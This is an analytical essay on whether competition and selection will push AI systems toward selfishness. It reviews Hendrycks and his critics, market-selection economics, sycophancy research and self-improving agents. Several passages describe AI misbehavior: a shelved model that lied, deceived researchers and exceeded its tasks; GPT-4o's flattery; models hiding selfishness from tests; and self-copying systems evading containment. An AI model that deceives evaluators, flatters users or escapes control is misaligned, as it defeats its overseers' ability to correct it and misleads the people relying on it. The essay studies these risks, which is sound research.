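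This definition is so broad that it counts any AI that spreads its own information as selfish. Selection favors whatever spreads, so saying that it favors selfishness is nearly a truism. An assistant that people copy because it is honest would also count as selfish, and nobody would worry about that. The alarming conclusion requires the further claim that the traits that spread best do so at people's expense.

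Natural selection sometimes favors helping others, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would protect humans. One of them is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so selection favors giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Two exact copies of an AI agent have r = 1, so selection favors any sacrifice in which one copy gains more than the other loses. Between an AI agent and a human, r is practically zero, so no benefit to the human would be large enough for selection to favor a sacrifice. Kin selection would therefore lead AI systems to favor one another over us.

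Reciprocity is another reason to help, but only if the other side can return the favor. Hendrycks expects humans to have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves, much as ravens have little to offer us. Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete other groups, but this would favor AI systems that help humans only if groups that included humans did better than groups that left them out.

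This reasoning is persuasive for AI systems that can reproduce without our help. But while people decide which systems to copy, they have something valuable to offer those systems, no matter how limited people's other abilities are. Hendrycks considers keeping AI systems dependent on people in this way, but expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce systems that get around this dependence.

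### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. They borrow this idea from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully copies resemble their originals, whether small changes in design cause small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves without producing new variants.

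Boudry and Friederich think traits are passed on differently in AI development than in typical natural selection. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, whereas AI developers also borrow from rivals and older systems. Boudry and Friederich conclude that this mixing of lineages weakens natural selection.

The argument that borrowing between developers weakens selection is only partly convincing. Borrowing makes it harder to say which model descends from which, but it lets a profitable technique spread faster. It does weaken selection for traits that merely accompany success, because a rival who adopts a training method doesn't copy the whole model. If a model's deceptiveness has nothing to do with the method, adopting the method won't make the rival's model deceptive.

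They attach more importance to the foresight of designers. Engineers choose which changes to try, and they choose which versions to keep, as breeders do with domestic animals. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire.

People have bred many dogs for obedience, and owners have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as fully as for wolves, and selection on dogs can be very strong, but much of it works against selfishness. However, people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

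Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection acts on AI, but bases his conclusion about selfishness on animals that evolved without human breeding. Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix, arguing that developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. But this leads to selfish AI only if selfish AI keeps a developer competitive, which is the point in dispute.

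Boudry and Friederich point to two risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power, that became safer under competition. Airlines have a commercial reason to avoid accidents and attacks. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

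Hendrycks also cites aviation, but to argue for regulation. He credits the Federal Aviation Administration with a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. Boudry and Friederich agree that regulation contributed, so these cases show that safety can improve alongside competition, not that competition causes the improvement. Airline passengers also have an obvious reason to avoid dangerous airlines, while people often keep returning to an addictive app.

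Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that engineers understand it less well. They accept that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why either should make it selfish.

### Does anything select for survival?

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, doubts that selection acts on whole AI systems the way it acts on animals. Every animal descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution shaped its abilities to serve survival. Machine learning selects parameters, network designs and training procedures for how well they perform tasks, and a system's own survival is not part of the objective. Many products also combine dozens of models that run for one job and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve.

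Drexler concludes that a basic drive to survive will not emerge by default, although a model can learn to imitate one from human writing. He worries more about AI that developers select for pleasing people. Like Hendrycks, he cites social media algorithms, and both attribute the harm these algorithms did to what companies selected for. Hendrycks would call the algorithms selfish, while Drexler says they did what people had selected them to do.

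Drexler's point is strongest for gradient descent, where a single network does not compete with others for survival. It is weaker for people's choices between finished products, which can spread a trait that nobody meant to select for. If customers keep whichever assistant is hardest to replace, for example, assistants that make themselves hard to replace will become more common.

### Direction and strength

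The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wanted it to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AI systems that please them, as well as principal-agent contracts, which give someone a reason to work in their employer's interest. Harris's 2026 model of programs that design their successors includes something like the first, since people decide how much computing power each line of programs receives.

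A much simpler model is enough to show where Hendrycks and his critics disagree. Suppose customers' choices give selfish models an advantage of s per round, so that they would leave 1 + s copies for every copy that other models leave. Developers test their models and reject a share d of the selfish ones, but never reject an unselfish one by mistake. Each round then multiplies the odds of selfishness by (1 + s)(1 − d), and selfishness spreads only if

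d < s/(1 + s)

| Advantage with customers (s) | Share of selfish models that developers must reject to stop the spread |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 90% |

If customers dislike selfish models, s is negative and selfishness declines even without testing. Stronger competition then makes it decline faster. For example, if competition doubles the effect of customers' choices, a selfish model's 10% handicap becomes 20%, just as a 10% advantage would.

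Hendrycks writes in his conclusion that the basic conditions assure evolution, which "leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". That doesn't follow, because in the model Lewontin's conditions determine neither the direction of selection (the sign of s) nor its strength. The premise that selection produces selfish traits concerns direction, as do Hendrycks's doubts about kin selection and reciprocity, which are reasons to think that selection would not favor helping humans.

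The premise that competition weakens control mostly concerns the strength of selection, because it depends on how d compares with s. Competition could lower d, for example if developers shorten their tests to release models sooner. Hendrycks says that anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AI will adapt slowly and that there will be few different agents and little competition. All three points bear on how fast a favored trait spreads, as does the number of generations, but they don't show whether selfishness is the favored trait.

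### Many breeders

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, an article by two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. It distinguishes controlled breeding (the "breeder" scenario) from uncontrolled evolution (the "ecosystem" scenario). Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction. But *Evolvable AI* argues that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring, and Boudry answers its objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

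One objection is that other people besides the developer select a model's traits. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so hobbyists, users and competitors all affect which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that later adopts the model may select for versions that hold people's attention or get past filters.

Boudry replies that competition between developers is still a form of breeding, since medieval crop varieties also came from the uncoordinated choices of thousands of farmers. He argues that varied tastes make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. He compares a platform that selects for attention to a tobacco company that designs an addictive cigarette. He accepts that the harm is real but attributes it to what people want rather than to blind evolution.

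Varied tastes among selectors can weaken selection for a trait, but they don't weaken a preference that all the selectors share. Suppose each selector has its own preference for or against a trait, typically worth 10% in fitness. If these preferences are independent, their average will typically be about 1% across 100 equally important selectors and about 0.1% across 10,000. But if all the selectors also share a 2% preference for whatever holds attention, that preference stays at 2% however many selectors there are. A small average also doesn't rule out danger, since a single harmful variety could do great damage without becoming common.

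Testing is also less effective when there are many selectors. Suppose only half of all developers test for selfishness, and models pass freely between those who test and those who don't. To stop selfish models from spreading, the developers who test have to reject twice the share of them given in the table. If selfish models leave more than twice as many copies as others, they will spread even if the tests are perfect.

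Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in their July response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They don't return to the number of selectors. Boudry also expects some AI systems to escape human control eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. The two sides mainly disagree about how close such an escape is. Rana and Singh add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

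### Selecting for ability

Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select for traits such as coat color or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily they can control an animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets humans control other species.

Boudry answers with a counterexample, chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. In July, Müller and colleagues responded only that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easy it is to control.

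The chess example shows that a system can be capable without being hard to control, but a chess program only has to produce legal moves. A company might want an agent that can use the company's email and servers and keep working when something goes wrong. Skill at getting around technical obstacles could also help the agent get around restrictions. If so, selecting for useful agents would make them harder to control as a correlated response, even if selection never favored disobedience itself.

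The eyespot experiments selected for two traits at once. Doing the same with obedience and ability would show how strong the trade-off between them is. If each improvement in obedience greatly reduces ability, developers will be under pressure to accept less obedience.

### Judging by behavior

The third objection is that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues call the evaluation of complex AI systems "phenotypic", meaning that developers can observe what a system does but can't follow how it works.

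Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. Their success shows that breeding by behavior can work, but not that it can rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less often than about three times in 10,000. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it could still fail on up to about 3,000 of them.

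Breeders have also produced harmful traits by accident. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on. A flaw in a popular AI model can have wider effects than a bad potato variety, which affects only the fields where farmers plant it, because every copy of the model has the flaw from the day of release.

Tests are also less reliable if the system can recognize them. A dog can't work out what its breeder wants and hide its temper until it has had puppies, but Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood the selection process would try to deceive its developers. They point out that such an AI would already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations while developers failed to respond effectively.

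Boudry doubts that current language models deceive in the biological sense. When a moth's markings fool a bird, the genes for those markings become more common. He argues that a deployed model gains nothing comparable by fooling someone and only imitates the deceptive people in its training text. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training.

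Müller and colleagues are right that the origin of deception makes little difference to its victims. The origin does matter for prediction, because selection doesn't explain a trait that came from imitation. But Boudry overstates the contrast with the moth. Imitation may produce the first deceptive answers, but if those answers earn reward, training makes them more common.

Testing can favor models that hide their selfishness. Suppose selfish models have a 10% advantage with customers, and tests catch half of those that are openly selfish but only 5% of those that hide it. Relative to unselfish models, the openly selfish ones would decline by 45% with each round of releases, while the hidden ones would grow by 4.5%. The hidden ones would take about 209 rounds to go from 1% to 99% of all models, or 52 years at four releases a year. Concealment would matter soon only if it brought a much larger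 advantage or if training often produced it to begin with.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's decision not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, bears on several of these arguments. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

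This supports Boudry and Friederich. A developer in a highly competitive market gave up a product launch because the model behaved badly, so competition doesn't always force developers to release whatever performs best. In the simple model above, d is greater than zero, at least at OpenAI. But we can't tell how large d is from one rejection without also knowing how many equally deceptive models passed their tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere.

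The case also gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Gangwar writes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its instructions, which is what we would expect if there were a trade-off between ability and control, although one model can't establish a correlation.

Rejecting a model affects later ones only if the developer changes what it passes on to them. If OpenAI finds what made GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive and removes it from the training data or methods, OpenAI selects against deception. If OpenAI only trains the next model until that model passes the same tests, it may select for deception that the tests don't catch.

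## How strongly do markets select among firms and models?

The prediction that competition will shape AI systems resembles an older one from economics, that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit. Economists have argued about the older prediction since 1950. They have also measured how much of an industry's improvement comes from selection among firms. Those measurements are a useful guide to the AI market, which still has a short record.

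### Firms that act as if they maximized profit

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profit, although managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could make predictions without this assumption. Suppose wages rise and no manager changes the size of the workforce. Firms that happen to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls. The selection term of the Price equation accounts for all of this change.

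Alchian didn't think the survivors would be the best possible firms. A firm needs positive profits to survive, and for that it only has to do better than its actual rivals, much as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody is loafing. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the first winner loses his lead. After ten years, around a hundred pairs are still playing. A company may also have lasted a century by chance, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many companies started.

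In *Essays in Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, and he compared asking businessmen how they make decisions to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), he says a firm's behavior may come from habit, chance or anything else. The firm prospers and expands if that behavior happens to match what a profit maximizer would do. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only with outside money. Friedman concluded that this "natural selection" supports the assumption that firms maximize profit.

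Sidney Winter examined that conclusion in his 1964 doctoral thesis. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

Selection among firms produces lasting change only if firms keep behaving the same way as they grow. Behavior that comes from chance has zero heritability. For example, a firm that grew this year because of a lucky guess is no more likely than other firms to guess right next year. Winter and Richard Nelson argued in a 1982 book that firms keep their behavior stable through routines, the standard procedures that settle most everyday decisions about prices and output. But these routines can be far from the best possible, and selection can spread only routines that some firm already has.

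New firms can also keep bringing in other ways of doing business. Suppose profit maximizers grow 5% faster per year than other firms, and new firms capture 5% of the market each year. If one new firm in five maximizes profit, the maximizers' share settles at about 43%.

Selection among firms is slow, too. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competing organizations took a very long time to reach a steady state, and weaker strategies often survived competition from stronger ones if they had grown enough early on. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the top performers' results eventually depend more on luck than on skill, and selection can work against the most skilled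 firms.

Later theory partly supports Friedman. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) shows that market selection favors profit maximizers in the model, but that the market's long-run behavior still differs from what economists would predict by assuming that every firm maximizes profit. So even when selection favors a trait, assuming that the whole population has it can give wrong predictions.

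### Measuring selection among firms

An industry's productivity, the output it gets from its workers, machines and materials, can rise because firms improve or because the more productive firms gain market share. Write qᵢ for firm i's market share and zᵢ for its productivity. If no firm enters or leaves, the change in average productivity is

Δz̄ = ΣΔqᵢzᵢ + ΣqᵢΔzᵢ + ΣΔqᵢΔzᵢ

Economists call these the between, within and cross terms. The between term is the selection term of the Price equation. The within and cross terms add up to the transmission term, which weights each firm's change by its new share instead of its old one.

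For example, suppose two firms each have half the market, with productivities of 100 and 120. The second then raises its productivity to 130 and its market share to 60%. The average, weighted by market share, rises from 110 to 118. Of those eight points, two come from the shift in market share (between), five from the second firm's improvement at its old share (within), and one from the combination of its higher productivity and larger share (cross).

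Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to US factories in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). The table gives their results for 1977 to 1987, first with the cross term separate and then with it divided between the other two. Net entry is the gain from new factories replacing those that closed.

| Source of productivity growth | Cross term separate | Cross term divided |
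|---|---|---|
| Within factories | 48% | 65% |
| Between factories | −8% | 10% |
| Cross | 34% | – |
| Net entry | 26% | 25% |

Whether surviving factories contributed through selection at all depends on how the cross term is treated. Closing a factory is clearly selection, but opening one is selection only if the new factory inherits its methods from successful older ones. Even if all net entry counts as selection, selection accounts for 18% to 35% of the growth.

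In *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found weak selection in more recent data on manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity rose more through improvement within firms than through market share shifting to more productive firms. Changes in firms' productivity explained roughly 15% to 20% of the variation in their growth, and their level of productivity explained less.

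These results suggest that a market would select only weakly for most single traits. If productivity changes explain 20% of the variation in growth, their correlation with growth is about 0.45. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with productivity changes and affects growth only through them, its correlation with growth would be about 0.13, and it would explain less than 2% of the variation.

Some of this apparent weakness may come from how economists measure productivity. Most studies use revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries such as concrete and ice, where they could observe quantities and prices separately. The more efficient producers tended to charge less, so revenue figures hid part of their advantage. Strong demand for a producer's goods also helped it survive, but raised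 its prices. Because efficiency and demand moved prices in opposite directions, earlier studies that used revenue had understated how much each affected survival.

The market was selecting for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. An AI company could likewise survive with an expensive, mediocre model if customers liked the model enough.

### What two companies' revenues show

The AI market has recently changed much faster than most manufacturing industries. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, *Fortune*, November 2026). OpenAI's nearly tripled to $10 billion over the same period (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, *The Next Web*, November 2026).

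The difference between two companies' growth in log revenue gives a selection coefficient for the year. Anthropic's log revenue grew by ln(17/1.4) ≈ 2.5 and OpenAI's by ln(3) ≈ 1.1, a gap of 1.4. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from about 30% to 63%. If the gap stayed at 1.4 a year, a company could go from 1% of a two-company market to 99% in less than seven years.

This is very strong selection between two companies, but it doesn't show which trait customers favored. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in many ways, including their models, prices, sales staff and access to computing power. With only two firms, every difference between them is perfectly correlated with growth. The same figures fit the explanation that customers reward honesty and the explanation that they reward coding skill. Separating these explanations would take many more products, or an experiment that changed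 one trait at a time.

The companies also count revenue differently. *Axios* reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. Counting partner sales in full would not change OpenAI's growth if it raised both years' figures by the same proportion. But if partner sales went from nothing to their current share during the year, it would add about 0.3 to OpenAI's growth and reduce the gap from 1.4 to about 1.1.

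Revenue also doesn't decide which company survives. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Neither would survive by Alchian's standard of positive profits. Both depend on outside money, which Friedman mentioned as an exception, so investors' beliefs about future models also determine which lines of models continue.

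### What do users reward?

*Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 Marginal Revolution post, describes how satisfied customers help a model reproduce by paying for it, recommending it and buying the next one from the same company. According to the post, this pressure is likely to favor usefulness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and is fairly benign overall. The post presents military buyers as a greater concern because they value obedience and may give terrible orders.

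OpenAI saw selection for flattery in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The released model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

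Flattery therefore had an advantage in training and in the trial with users, then a large disadvantage once the public noticed it. Users who rate an answer quickly are judging how it feels at the time, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear. OpenAI would have kept the update if it had relied on ratings alone.

An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues supports the idea that users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), about 1,600 people read or received advice on conflicts with other people. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers varied the sycophancy themselves, the result shows what people were responding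 to, unlike the revenue figures. But saying you would use a model again is weaker evidence than paying for it, and flattery might matter less to a company buying a coding agent.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly on success with an audience. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 items, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

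Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new items for false claims. The table shows the percentage in which it found them.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
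| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Bad behavior, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior, rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior, despite instructions to be truthful. Several of the changes are small. If each model wrote one message per item, the rise from 0.91% to 1.43% is about five more sales pitches, which could easily be chance, and the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is about 32 more posts, which is unlikely to be chance.

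That last increase is also larger than the audience's choices alone should produce. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share of a rare trait, and only if messages with the trait always win. If posts with false claims beat accurate ones 60% of the time, their share would rise by only about a fifth, but the share in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. Qwen may have learned a broader habit, such as writing more dramatically, that led it to invent details. Training it on the audience's comments may have added to the effect. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the rise came from selection.

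Llama's social media posts were the exception, as they became more popular and contained fewer false claims. The same selection for popularity increased disinformation in another model, which suggests that the result depends on what else each model can do to please an audience.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training on simulated customers therefore made the pitches more attractive to people. False claims can't explain much of this improvement, because their share rose by only 0.3 percentage points. In Sober's terms, there was probably selection *for* some other persuasive quality and, at most, selection *of* false claims.

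### Families of open models

Developers can download an open model, train it further and publish the result, which others may then modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these lines of descent among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants. Eighteen were direct, and only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own. When reproduction is this unequal, the effective population size is far below the number of models.

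Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, so there is some inheritance. But two models made from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random and independent, each sibling would usually be closer to the parent than to the other sibling, because the two would have changed in different ways.

Suppose each child changes a trait with probability u, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − u, and two siblings match each other with probability (1 − u)² + u². Siblings are more likely to match each other than their parent only when u is above one half. Licenses, the legal terms of use, changed in 15% of cases and tasks in 23%, so neither trait is likely to explain the pattern unless the changes were concentrated in certain families. Other parts of the records probably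 change in most children, perhaps because developers use the same software to fill them in.

Many changes had a consistent direction. Licenses tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent violation of the parent model's terms. 84% of license changes followed a single ordering of licenses. Models listed fewer languages, and increasingly listed only English. Their documentation was about half as long as the parent's.

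Laufer and colleagues call these trends drift and suggest that market pressure may cause some of them. The changes occur between parent and child models, so they belong to the Price equation's transmission term and are not evidence of selection. They are also too consistent to be drift in the population-genetic sense. Measuring selection for permissive licenses would require checking whether models with such licenses leave more descendants.

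The records also contain developers' descriptions of their models rather than measurements of behavior. A model's entry may give its license and language but not how often it lies. Running the same honesty test on parent and child models in several large families would show how well honesty is inherited. Counting each tested model's descendants would then show whether honesty helps a model spread.

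### When rivals copy each other

Alchian considered imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which part caused the success. Imitation spreads useful practices, but it also removes the differences between firms that selection depends on.

Suppose every firm closes half the gap between its own value of a trait and the industry average in each round. The differences halve each round, so the trait's variance falls to a quarter, and so does the selection term of the Price equation. After three rounds, both are one sixty-fourth of what they were, unless firms have introduced new differences.

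AI developers copy one another quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Even if being first had given OpenAI an advantage as large as the 1.4-a-year gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, five months of that advantage would have raised OpenAI's odds in the market by only about 80%.

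The practice spread far more than OpenAI's market share did. If the population consists of firms, a rival's adoption of a practice is transmission in the Price equation, and economists count it as improvement within the firm. If the population consists of practices, the same adoption is a successful copy, so it counts as selection. Selection among practices can therefore be strong even though shifts between firms account for only a small share of productivity growth. Forecasting which companies will dominate requires a measure of selection among firms, but forecasting how AI systems will behave requires a measure of selection among practices.

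Imitation can also protect a harmful trait. If every leading assistant flatters its users about equally, customers who dislike flattery have no better product to switch to. Competition between the existing assistants then can't reduce flattery, no matter how much customers would pay for an honest assistant.

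## Can selection predict AIs that copy or redesign themselves?

Developers, customers and investors choose among today's AI systems, even when they choose carelessly or copy a rival's choice. AI systems that copied themselves without permission would take that choice away. If AI systems designed their own successors, people could still choose among the successors, but the systems would determine the options.

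### Evolution without a breeder

Müller and colleagues use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their ecosystem scenario, AI systems evolve without humans selecting them. For this to happen, the systems must be able to copy themselves and pass on changes to their copies. The environment must also be open, meaning that the number of copies a system leaves depends on how well it gets computing power and avoids removal, rather than on a developer's decision.

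Müller and colleagues don't think this requires human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects although it is far simpler than they are. The researchers think it matters more whether AI systems become complex enough for evolution to make them more complex still.

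They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, because an AI system can pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up a gene from an unrelated lineage. A language model might similarly work out which function it needs to survive, find code for it and add that to itself.

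AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Uncontrolled evolution would also require the copies to differ and to keep making copies of their own for many generations.

### What evolved in Tierra

The case for expecting selfish behavior rests partly on experiments with very simple programs. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Short programs copied themselves inside a simulated computer, with occasional errors, and competed for its memory and processor time.

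Programs in an earlier system by Steen Rasmussen also copied themselves with errors, but *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* reports that mutations produced so many unstable programs that scientific experiments were impossible. Ray designed a programming language better suited to evolution and stopped programs from writing in one another's memory.

The only selection pressure in Tierra was for fast copying. Programs became shorter, since short programs take less time to copy. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by running the copying code in other programs' memory. Ray's rule did not prevent this. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes the hyper-parasites, defenses against parasites, exchange of code between programs, and eventual cooperation that followed.

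Shorter programs were easy to predict from the selection pressure, but the parasites' success is harder to predict because it depends on how common they are. Suppose that each host leaves one copy, and that the number of copies each parasite leaves is twice the hosts' share of the population. When hosts make up 90% of the programs, each parasite leaves 1.8 copies, 80% more than a host. If that advantage were constant, parasites would grow from 10% to 99% of the population in 12 generations. But the advantage shrinks as hosts become rarer and disappears when they make up half the population, so the population settles at half hosts and half parasites.

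Other artificial-life simulations have produced similar interactions, so it is reasonable to expect some parasitism wherever programs copy themselves and can use one another's code. The evidence for how AI systems would treat people is much weaker, because Tierra contained no people for the programs to exploit or cooperate with. Tierra also doesn't show how easily self-copying begins, because experiments of this type usually start with programs that a person wrote to copy themselves, as *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes.

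### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues think some current AI research is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to improve coding agents. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

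The machine started with one coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the machine chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The machine tested the new agent on programming tasks and put it in the archive if it could still edit code. Agents were more likely to become parents if they had higher scores and fewer offspring, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

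The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing software, compared with 20% for the original agent. The language model's parameters did not change, so all the improvement came from the code around it. That code also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19% of a larger set of tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

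On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the machine used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. About seven of the 24 points gained did not carry over. Some of those seven points were probably luck, which is expected when choosing the best of many agents by a short test.

Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that decide which agents reproduce. He is right that people controlled the selection. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents in the archive, and ran everything in an isolated environment. But the agents proposed the changes themselves, so people controlled the variation much less than a dog breeder who picks both parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, the process could make misalignment worse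 over generations.

A later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets agents change the procedure they use to propose and make improvements. It still builds on the original's archive of agents. Giving agents control over how they change does not remove the breeder, but letting them decide which agents reproduce would.

### Does containment breed resistance?

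If AI systems began to copy themselves freely, people would try to remove them. Müller and colleagues argue that any containment that is less than 100% effective would select for systems that can get around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be absolute.

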